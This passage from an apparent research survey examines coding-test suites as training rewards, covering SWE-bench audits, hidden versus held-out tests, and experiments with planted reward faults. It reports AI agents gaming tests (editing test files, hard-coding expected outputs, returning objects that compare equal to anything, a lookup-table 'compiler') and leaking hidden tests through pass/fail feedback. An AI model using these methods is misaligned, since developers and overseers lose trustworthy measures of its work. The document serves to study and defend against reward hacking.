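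Even the paper's main example is debatable. Django's database code passes a password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The gold patch converts the password to text, and the original tests use only text passwords. The new tests reject 25 patches that leave out the conversion and so fail when the password is a number. According to the paper's summary, the issue asked only for a different way of calling the program. Handling numbers is sensible, but a reviewer judging by the issue alone might have classed these patches as undecided, like the 51 in the PatchDiff study.

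### Correct patches that fail

These studies started with patches that had passed, so they could find wrong patches but not correct ones that the original tests had rejected. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) instead examined the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

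The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required a particular implementation. In one, the tests for Pylint, a code-checking tool, imported a function called `get_annotation` that was not mentioned in the issue, so a correct patch without a function of that name failed before any test ran. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that was missing from the description. For example, one SymPy pull request had fixed three issues, but the task description covered only one, so models fixed that issue and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

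In its summary, OpenAI says all of the 59.4% have tests that reject correct solutions, but its detailed account lists flaws in the tests, the description or both. The 75 tasks in the two large groups clearly fit the summary's wording. The 59.4% doesn't represent the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, but the audit did not cover all 500 or estimate how many wrong patches pass.

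To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. Reviewers can't easily judge a test's fairness from the issue and one correct patch, because they have to imagine other correct patches that would fail the test.

Unfair tests can also favour a model that remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release history. If such a task were used in training, a correct patch would earn the reward only if it used the expected parameter name, so the model would be rewarded for remembering it.

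OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks in several programming languages, but withdrew the advice after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the second audit, came out in July 2026, after the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. Agents based on OpenAI's Codex then ran tests and inspected the code for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review judged 249 broken (34.1%). From the two results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

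The audit counts both errors, since "broken" includes suites that accept incomplete fixes. But nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the estimate omits any faults in them. Reviewing some of them for comparison would also have shown how often the reviewers call a sound task broken.

The audit probably misses many suites that are too weak. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. By contrast, the tests added in SWE-ABS rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 97 of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks. These figures are not directly comparable, because SWE-ABS drew only from tasks that some agent had solved and counted a task even if only one patch was rejected, which might have been correct. Still, the audit's filter looks partly at failed attempts, so it is better suited to finding unfair tests than wrong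 patches that pass. Other researchers have since worked on repairing the benchmark.

### Why more tests can make the second error worse

As with contest suites, adding tests can make a suite reject more correct patches, but it can't make the suite accept any that the old tests reject. For example, the test that imports `get_annotation` stays in the suite no matter how many tests are added. Adding tests did little harm on contest problems, because the problem statement determines which outputs are acceptable. An issue specifies much less, and a test writer who needs an expected result usually takes it from the gold patch.

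Suppose the developer who fixed the leap-year function also made it raise an error for the year 0. A model that writes tests from the gold patch might test for that error. A patch that answers "yes" for the year 0 would then fail, although the issue was only about 1900. Checking that the gold patch passes the new test can't reveal the problem, because the test was based on that patch.

If a trainer added every test that PatchDiff found, about 30 of every 100 passing patches would lose their reward. Judging by the sample of 77, eight or nine of these 30 would be definitely wrong, one or two definitely right, and about 20 would differ from the gold patch in ways the issue doesn't settle. The policy would no longer be rewarded for some wrong patches, but much of what it learned from the new tests would be how to guess the developers' unstated choices.

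SWE-ABS loosens tests so that they reject fewer correct patches. For Astropy, an astronomy library, GPT-5 wrote a test that compared an error message word for word. The revised test checks only that the message includes terms such as "expected" and "found" and the names of the relevant columns. A clear message that used "missing" instead of "expected" would still fail. Loosening a test too far lets wrong patches through again.

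If the extra behaviour matters, the task's makers can state it in the issue. For example, a sentence saying that a database password may be a number would make the new Django test fair to all 25 patches it rejects, without weakening the test.

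## Visible, hidden and held-out tests, 2025 and 2026

SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, while MBPP includes all three tests for a problem in the prompt. A reward based on tests can use either arrangement or a mix of the two. Hiding tests makes the answers much harder to copy but doesn't strengthen a weak suite. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured both effects, mostly on finished models rather than models in training.

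### Three roles for a test

A *visible test* is a test the policy can read or run while it works. A *hidden test* is one the policy cannot see but that decides its reward. A *held-out test* is also hidden from the policy but does not affect its reward. Researchers run it afterwards to measure, for example, how many of the rewarded programs are wrong.

In the leap-year task, the policy could be allowed to run visible tests for 2024 and 2023, the reward could also require passing a hidden test for 1900, and a researcher could hold out a test for 2000.

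| Program | Visible (2024, 2023) | Hidden (1900) | Reward | Held-out (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | passes | passes | 1 | passes |
| Without the 400 rule | passes | passes | 1 | fails |
| Checks only division by 4 | passes | fails | 0 | passes |
| "Yes" for 2024 only | passes | passes | 1 | fails |

One of the three wrong programs fails the hidden test and gets no reward. The other two fail the held-out test, but a failure there doesn't show whether the program contains an honest mistake or a hard-coded answer.

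Held-out tests stay a fair measure only if nobody acts on the results. If a trainer scores ten versions of a model on them and keeps the best, that version's score will tend to be a little too high.

Papers use "visible", "hidden" and "held-out" loosely. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) calls the tests an agent can run "validation" tests and describes its held-out suite as hidden. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) refers to a benchmark's tests as hidden, although its model never earned a reward from them. The model isn't being trained during an evaluation, so the benchmark score takes the place of the reward.

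### What hiding prevents

A policy that can't see a test can't copy its expected output or edit the file that contains it, but it may still pass by luck. The function that answers "yes" only for 2024 earns the reward in the table because the hidden test's expected answer happens to be "no". About 76% of years are not leap years, so the function would pass a single hidden test on a random year about that often. When a trainer splits a suite into visible and hidden parts, the hidden part needs a variety of expected answers as well as new inputs.

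Hiding tests makes no difference to honest mistakes such as the missing 400 rule. Most of the wrong programs Zhang found on MBPP contained such mistakes, so hiding the MBPP tests would have left most of the false positives in place.

A policy can also learn what hidden tests usually check without seeing them. Suppose the suites for date problems nearly always include a century year such as 1900 but hardly ever a year divisible by 400. Over thousands of rollouts, programs that treat century years as non-leap years earn more reward than programs that don't, so training reinforces that rule. Programs that also make the exception for years divisible by 400 earn no more, and slightly less if the extra code sometimes introduces an error. Training therefore doesn't reinforce the exception, and the policy's programs drift toward the cases that test writers tend to check.

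### What pass and fail messages reveal

Agents often submit a program several times, and each result reveals some information about the hidden tests. A single pass or fail is one bit, so ten results can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, and fourteen are enough in principle to identify one year among 9,999. A result that lists every test separately carries up to one bit per test, so ten submissions to a suite of 20 tests could reveal up to 200 bits.

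In the leap-year task, each test expects either "yes" or "no". If a program that always answers "no" fails the first and fourth tests and passes the others, the results give the policy the expected answer to every test, though not yet the years the tests use.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives agents a testing script that prints the input and expected output when a test fails. This does no harm there because the agents can already read those tests. If a trainer used the same script with hidden tests, each failure would reveal one of them to the policy. It is safer to let the policy run the visible tests any number of times and to run the hidden tests once, after the final submission.

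### Tests that contradict the task

Hacking is hard to measure when a wrong program might be an honest attempt. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by giving agents tasks whose tests contradict the description. For the leap-year function, such a test would expect "yes" for 1900. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. An agent that passes every test must have broken these instructions, so the share of tasks it passes is its *cheating rate*.

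The tasks came from 349 issues in SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems in LiveCodeBench. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote two versions of each. The one-off version changes one expected result, and the conflicting version adds a check that contradicts an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues discarded altered tests that the original fix or an empty patch could pass. They couldn't do this for the LiveCodeBench problems because they had no reference solutions. By default, the agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times.

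On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Models were also more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task if the original was easy, so cheating doesn't look like a last resort on hard tasks.

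Cheating was much rarer on LiveCodeBench (2.9% for GPT-5 on the one-off tasks), but the rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting problems when the prompt only asked for a function that met the specification and told them not to modify the tests. With the strictest prompt, which told them to stop and explain if a test was flawed, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

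The agents cheated in four main ways. They edited the tests, handled tested inputs as special cases, counted earlier calls so that the same input could return different outputs, or returned objects that compared as equal to anything. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful attempts. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time.

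These differences explain why restricting access to the tests reduced cheating more for some models than for others. When agents could read the tests but not change them, Opus 4.1 cheated much less, because it had relied mostly on editing them. The other three methods of cheating still worked. Hiding the tests completely brought cheating close to zero for all models. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs general enough to satisfy an unexpected test.

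Hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks, and read-only access restored them. The scores probably fell because much of the specification is in the tests. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many issues that left out something the tests required, such as the name of a function, which an agent has to guess if it can't read the tests.

Averaged over the models, allowing several attempts raised the share of original SWE-bench tasks solved from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. The agents could already read the tests, so the messages gave them no new information, and repeated failure seems to have caused the extra cheating. In one Django task, GPT-5 first wrote a correct solution and recognised that the remaining test was contradictory. After five failed attempts, it created a value that compared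 as equal to any text. Giving agents a way to report a faulty task and stop cut the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

Some of this behaviour is less serious than "cheating" suggests. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the agents corrected a test that was wrong, which a developer might welcome. Sonnet 3.7, for example, reversed a faulty check in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and said so in its final summary, though the change broke an explicit instruction.

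Zhong and colleagues trained no model, but training sets contain impossible tasks by accident, because some tests reject every correct program. If the policy can read such a test, it can earn the reward only by breaking the specification, and training reinforces the rollouts that do so. If the test is hidden, correct programs still fail, but so does nearly everything else. The rewards in the group are then usually all zero, so the group contributes nothing to the GRPO update.

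### Visible features and held-out combinations

Zhao and colleagues gave agents much larger tasks. In each of their benchmark's 30 tasks, an agent writes a whole program from a specification, starting from an almost empty template. The reference solution for the smallest task, a parser for the JSON data format, is about 1,500 lines long, and the one for the largest, an operating system kernel, is about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, such as whether a database can select rows, join two tables or group results. The held-out tests combine those features, for example in a query that joins two tables and groups the results by a column from one of them. The reference solution passes both suites.

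The result for each program is the difference between two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

About 2,000 runs used Codex, Claude Code, and OpenCode with several open models. A search program repeatedly asked the agent for improvements and tracked its scores on the visible tests. Almost every combination of agent and search method scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's visible and held-out scores, for example, differed by about 43 to 48 points with every search method.

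The gap grew with program size, by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, according to the paper's summary. The detailed results put the increase at 27 points and apply it to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. At that rate, the 90th percentile would be about 50 points higher for the kernel than for the JSON parser, because the kernel is 73 times as long. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for the longest group, where at least one program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

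Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The 2,000 runs also cover only 30 tasks, and runs on the same task share its peculiarities, so the runs are weaker evidence about size than 2,000 independent runs would be.

Size is also mixed up with how thoroughly the visible tests cover the program. Long tasks have about as many visible tests as short ones:

| Lines in the reference solution | Tasks | Average lines | Visible tests per task | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
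|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 8,000 | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| 25,000 to 110,000 | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The longest programs have about a ninth as many tests per line as the shortest. Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests. An experiment that kept the density of tests constant would show whether length matters on its own. Either way, a test suite that is adequate as a reward for a short program may be far too small for a long one.

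### How much of the gap is hacking

Zhao and colleagues call the difference the "reward hacking gap". They argue that the held-out tests check only what the specification requires, so an agent that met it would pass both suites, and a positive gap reflects an agent gaming the visible tests. A gap does show that a program falls short of its specification, but the leap-year program without the 400 rule would also leave a gap, even though it isn't an attempt to game the tests. *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 testbed for studying reward hacking, does not treat failing hidden tests as hacking by itself, and most of the evidence from SpecBench fits that rule better.

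Some of the gap was certainly hacking. Asked to write a C compiler, Codex produced a program that looked up the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program selected the table because it scored higher. No training took place, but training with a reward based on the same visible tests would have reinforced the table over the real compiler.

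But such cases were rare. Far more programs resembled a database that passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had produced, because the agent had written each feature separately. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate hacking.

Weaker models, as measured by a general knowledge exam, had larger gaps than stronger ones, although both did equally well on the visible tests. This would be expected if the gap mostly measures incompetence. In the experiment with contradictory tests, which models could pass only by hacking, the stronger models generally passed more often.

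Another experiment added tests of combined features to the visible suite. If agents had neglected the combinations only because nothing rewarded them, this should have closed most of the gap. It did for one database, where the gap fell from 35 points to 9, or about one of the task's 11 held-out tests. For the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. On those tasks the combinations were probably just hard to get right.

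The clearest evidence comes from Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its development relied on the "torture suite" of the widely used compiler GCC, which contains more than 900 C programs. On the benchmark, Claude's C Compiler passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Because the visible tests played no part in its development, gaming them can't explain the gap.

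Nearly all of its failures were on invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. The torture suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so the developers got a compiler that did this but largely failed to reject invalid programs. The 14.5 points probably understate the problem, because 150 of the held-out tests come from the torture suite. If the compiler passed all of those again, it passed only about two thirds of the other 149.

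A gap of zero doesn't mean that a program is correct, either. Some of the compilers that agents wrote for this task had no gap because they didn't work at all and failed both suites. Researchers therefore need to report the held-out score along with the gap.

Whatever causes the gap, a reward based on the visible tests would go to programs that don't meet their specification. The remedy depends on the cause. The lookup table would have failed hidden tests, but the database would have passed hidden tests of single features, as it passed the visible ones. Only tests that combine the features would have lowered its reward.

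Longer searches didn't eliminate the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the runs, and in several settings the largest gaps grew. In an earlier study by the same group, which the paper includes, agents tried to speed up small pieces of GPU code. The agents could measure the speed of each piece, and the researchers measured whether it also made the training of a full model faster. In 73.8% of evaluations, the piece became faster but the full training did not. The gap between the success rates on the agents' measure and the researchers' measure grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 of the search to 57.8 at step 100. These figures, too, include honest optimisations that didn't carry over, so they don't measure how much deliberate hacking there was.

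### Held-out tests against a model judge

Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests with other ways of detecting hacks. Agents worked on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder that contained the visible tests and the testing script, and they could edit both. The researchers held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. They also watched for changes to the test files and had language models judge the submitted programs. People reviewed the flagged cases.

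Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning that the tests accepted only one of several right answers or broke the problem's own rules. On the other 145, clear hacks were rare. Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded tested outputs in 0.7% of its submissions, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in 2.1% and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. On the ambiguous problems, the three agents hard-coded outputs four, three and two times, respectively. Unfair tests therefore seem to encourage hacking, though nine problems are too few to estimate a rate.

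Across all the problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks and three were what Gabor's group calls *heuristic solutions*, which follow some method but don't solve the problem in general. For example, a heuristic solution might try every possibility for small inputs and return a fixed answer for large ones. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed a special case. Counting every held-out failure as a hack would therefore have mislabeled at least four of the 14.

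The held-out tests also missed some wrong programs, including three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, which passed every visible and held-out test because the problems' tests were badly distributed. Holding out a random part of an existing suite has this weakness because the held-out part has the same gaps as the rest. If a leap-year suite tests only 2024, 2023 and 1900, no split of it can reveal a missing 400 rule. Zhao and colleagues wrote held-out tests of a different kind from the visible ones, which takes more work but can expose honest mistakes as well as copied answers.

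Language models did better as judges. Given the problem and the submitted program, GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and missed none of the known cases. Held-out tests added so little that Gabor and colleagues dropped them when they tested further models. However, the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code included only 12 known cases. People also didn't check every program that all the methods had passed, so GPT-5 may have missed cases that nobody found.

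Contest programs are also short. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as judges to detect cheating in agents' transcripts, the judges caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files. Some agents described code that contradicted the task as necessary for "backward compatibility", and the judges classified it as legitimate. Held-out tests take less computing power than a judge and aren't affected by an agent's explanations. In the EvilGenie results, no hard-coded program passed all the held-out tests on an unambiguous problem, so held-out tests are a reasonable first filter for hard-coding.

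### Hard-coding after training

These studies tested finished models whose training was not public. Wu and colleagues looked for hacks in a model they had trained themselves. They fine-tuned open Qwen models on solutions to synthetic contest problems, then trained them with GRPO on 40,000 more such problems. They read 700 of a trained model's programs by hand, four for each of 175 recent LiveCodeBench problems.

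Sixty of the programs (8.6%) contained a hack pattern. In 56, the model hard-coded example inputs and outputs, and in the other four it printed a constant or a similar guess. Only one of the 60 passed the benchmark's tests, and it also contained a correct general method, so the hacks contributed almost nothing to the model's score.

The paper compares this one program with 566 passing programs, which would be a pass rate of 81%. But it reports pass rates of 55.8% and 63.4% for its two main models on the same benchmark, which would give about 390 to 440 passing programs. One hack among that many is still very few, so the error, if it is one, doesn't affect the conclusion.

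The count shows that hacking didn't inflate the benchmark score, but training may still have rewarded it. The benchmark used held-out tests, and a program had to pass all of them to count. In training, a program that passed at least one test received a reward of five times the fraction of tests passed, and one that ran but passed none received 0. Suppose a suite has 20 tests, two of which are the examples printed in the problem. A program that hard-codes the answers to both receives 0.5. If the other seven rollouts in a group of eight run but pass nothing, GRPO gives the hard-coded program an advantage of √7, or about +2.65. A fully correct program in its place would get the same advantage, because GRPO cancels differences in scale.

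The hard-coded program would get no reward if the reward were all-or-nothing, or if the tests used to compute it left out the printed examples. Honest attempts usually pass some tests too, so the case should arise mainly on problems that are too hard for the policy. Wu and colleagues report that their models occasionally exploited special cases for partial reward late in training. They counted hack patterns only in a trained model, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the 8.6% was there before reinforcement learning.

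## How reward errors change what a model learns, 2025 and 2026

Every suite described so far accepts some wrong programs, rejects some correct ones, or does both, and these errors are not random. When researchers planted non-random errors in a reward, the results ranged from a short delay to a complete loss of ability. Several other researchers have concluded that errors like a test suite's slow training without changing what the model eventually learns, but their argument assumes that the errors are random.

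### Why random errors only slow learning

Suppose a check accepts any wrong program with probability $a$ (the false-positive rate) and rejects any correct program with probability $b$ (the false-negative rate). Let $r^*$ be the reward the program deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward it gets on average is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = a + (1 - a - b)\,r^*.$$

If $a$ is 0.15 and $b$ is 0.05, a wrong program earns 0.15 on average and a correct one earns 0.95. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, and this removes $a$ because every program's average includes it. The difference between correct and wrong programs remains, but it has shrunk from 1 to

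$$J = 1 - a - b = 0.80.$$

$J$ is Youden's index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong programs equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong programs more often than correct ones.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in large groups the expected advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the faulty rewards. If half of the policy's programs are correct, the error rates above reduce this difference from 2.00 without reward errors to 1.61, or 80% of its error-free value, as expected. If only a tenth are correct, it falls from 3.33 to 1.90, or 57%, so the same error rates weaken the signal more on hard problems.

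In the simplest version of their model, the policy chooses between a correct and a wrong solution. If $p$ is the probability of the wrong one and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero, and a smaller $J$ only slows this. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", and estimate that a check with $J = 0.5$ needs roughly twice as much training as a perfect one. When $J$ is zero the policy learns nothing, and when $J$ is negative training makes the policy worse.

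This finding holds only if the policy sometimes writes a correct program, because training can't reinforce what never appears, and if training omits the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. With the penalty, the policy settles where reward and penalty balance. A lower $J$ moves that point closer to the reference model, so random errors lower the final result as well.

GRPO compares programs written for the same problem, so each problem's own $J$ matters. The rates in Zhou's comparison give an overall $J$ of 0.46 for CodeContests, 0.62 for HardTests and 0.82 for AutoCode, which makes the contest suites look usable. But in the more than 4,000 CodeContests problems whose suites rejected nearly everything, $J$ was between −0.1 and 0.1.

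### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran the tests on each program, then flipped the verdict at random with set probabilities. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved in one try after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Solved |
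|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | | 12.8% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The experiment is weaker evidence that noisy training reaches the same endpoint as clean training, since every noisy run finished below the clean one. The researchers leave open what longer training would do.

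False positives also do more harm than false negatives at the same $J$ of 0.3. The paper connects this to its analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts the opposite, that learning is faster without false negatives. The standard deviation is a better explanation. In groups of eight, for a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the expected difference in advantage is about 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives.

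In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, with the fraction of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, they occasionally reversed every test result for a group of 16 rollouts. This turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$, so if it happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)A$. Some updates push the policy in exactly the wrong direction, but more push it in the right one as long as $p$ is below a half.

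Late in training, the model trained without reward errors scored 89.0% on 90 validation problems, measured by the share of tests passed. The score was 88.4% with 20% of groups reversed, 87.0% with 30% and 80.6% with 40%. The small differences are within the uncertainty. At 20%, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Errors in single programs did more damage than errors in whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual programs 10% of the time, the final score was 86.3%, compared with 88.3% for reversing whole groups equally often and 88.4% for no errors. They ran the single-program version only twice, but there is good reason to expect the difference. If all 16 programs in a group fail every test, reversing the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. Reversing one program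 gives a wrong answer an advantage close to +4, and at a 10% rate at least one reversal happens in 81% of such groups.

The group version also can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. In a side experiment, the researchers gave the two errors separate rates and applied each to the whole group. With rates of 0.15 and 0.05, the advantages stay the same 80.75% of the time, reverse 0.75% of the time, and otherwise become zero because all the rewards are equal. Swapping the rates gives the same percentages.

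Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported even greater tolerance in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, when this team flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of 500 problems still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although $J$ is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. Tolerance of random errors therefore depends on the model as well as on $J$.

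### Why a test suite's errors are different

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they note that this doesn't represent a check that makes the same mistakes every time. They also treat MBPP's three tests as the truth in both training and validation, so any wrong program that passes them counts as correct, even in the run "without errors".

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a *random* error as one that depends only on whether the answer is correct. A *systematic* error depends on the question and the answer, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain word. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors, but it can learn to trigger or avoid systematic ones. A fixed test suite always accepts the same wrong programs, so its errors are systematic.

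In the group of eight leap-year attempts, the three-test suite accepts both correct programs and three of the six wrong ones, so $a$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0 and $J$ is 0.5. If the errors were random, the policy would still learn to write only correct programs, though more slowly. However, all three wrongly accepted programs omit the 400 rule. $J$ is 1 for programs that check only division by 4 and 0 for those without the 400 rule, so training removes the first mistake, but the reward does not discourage the second.

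It may even spread the second. In the fuller model that Rad and colleagues analyse, the solution that is most common at the start eventually takes over from others with equal reward, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. In the leap-year group, the program without the 400 rule starts with three attempts and the correct program with two, so the wrong program would take over. This is only a rough prediction, because real policies don't choose from a short list of separate solutions, and two programs that share most of their code may become more likely together.

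One MBPP experiment included errors of this less random kind. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's real score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2% while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a judge of about 30 billion parameters, the real score peaked at 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for real tests. They did only one training run with each judge, and the judges differed in accuracy as well as in the kinds of mistakes they made.

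### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues needed a task with a perfect check to separate the kinds of error. They chose sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and deliberately added faults to the check. They trained two open base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, and recorded both the faulty and the true reward at every step. They then tested each model on 500 new problems. The table shows the share solved in one try.

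| Fault in the check | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
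| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers distinguish three outcomes. One is a *delay*, in which the true reward lags behind clean training but ends up about as high. Random errors mostly caused delays, although OLMo finished well behind clean training when the check rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives also caused delays, because the models learned to avoid whatever the check rejected. In the most extreme case, the check rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words until the language detector no longer classified its answers as English.

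In a *plateau*, the true reward rises and then levels off too early. When the check accepted answers within a tolerance of the right one, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50. Almost all rollouts then earned the same reward, so training no longer pushed the models toward exact answers.

In a *collapse*, the true reward falls, here almost to zero. Models rewarded for "python" began to write Python-like code instead of adding the word to a normal answer. Nothing ran the code, so they invented its output. For the sum above, one model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Rewarding "Certainly" did less harm because the models could open with the word and then solve the problem as usual.

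The plateaus and collapses also appeared with other random seeds, in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and, with small variations, under two other training algorithms.

### Conditional advantage and how common the trigger is

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words by a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They take all the answers that contain the trigger, calculate each one's advantage using the true reward, and average:

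$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers containing trigger $t$, and $A^*$ is the true advantage. $C(t)$ is positive if answers with the trigger are correct more often than the rest, and negative if less often.

To test the idea, they looked for three-token phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the untrained OLMo model's answers. They trained on all 30 suitable phrases with a positive conditional advantage and on about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. Each run rewarded any answer that contained its phrase. Four of them show the pattern:

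| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether it was common or rare, because correct answers often contained it and training on those answers made it more common. A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse; with "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt. A rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage died out before it could do much harm. Each phrase had only one run, and some runs stopped early at a four-hour limit, so the general pattern is better evidence than any single result.

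The starting error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of the check that accepted answers close to the right one, so that it accepted near misses only above the answer or only below it. The narrower check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet both models ended up worse, especially OLMo. A range on both sides rewards rough accuracy, while a one-sided range probably teaches the model to overshoot or undershoot.

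The effect of a fault also depends on the model. In runs that started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, the "python" fault was harmless because the model never wrote the word. Accepting near misses caused collapse instead of a plateau at every tolerance except the smallest, probably because this model could already get close to the correct answer. Auditing the check alone would not have revealed either difference.

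### Conflicting results that the distinction explains

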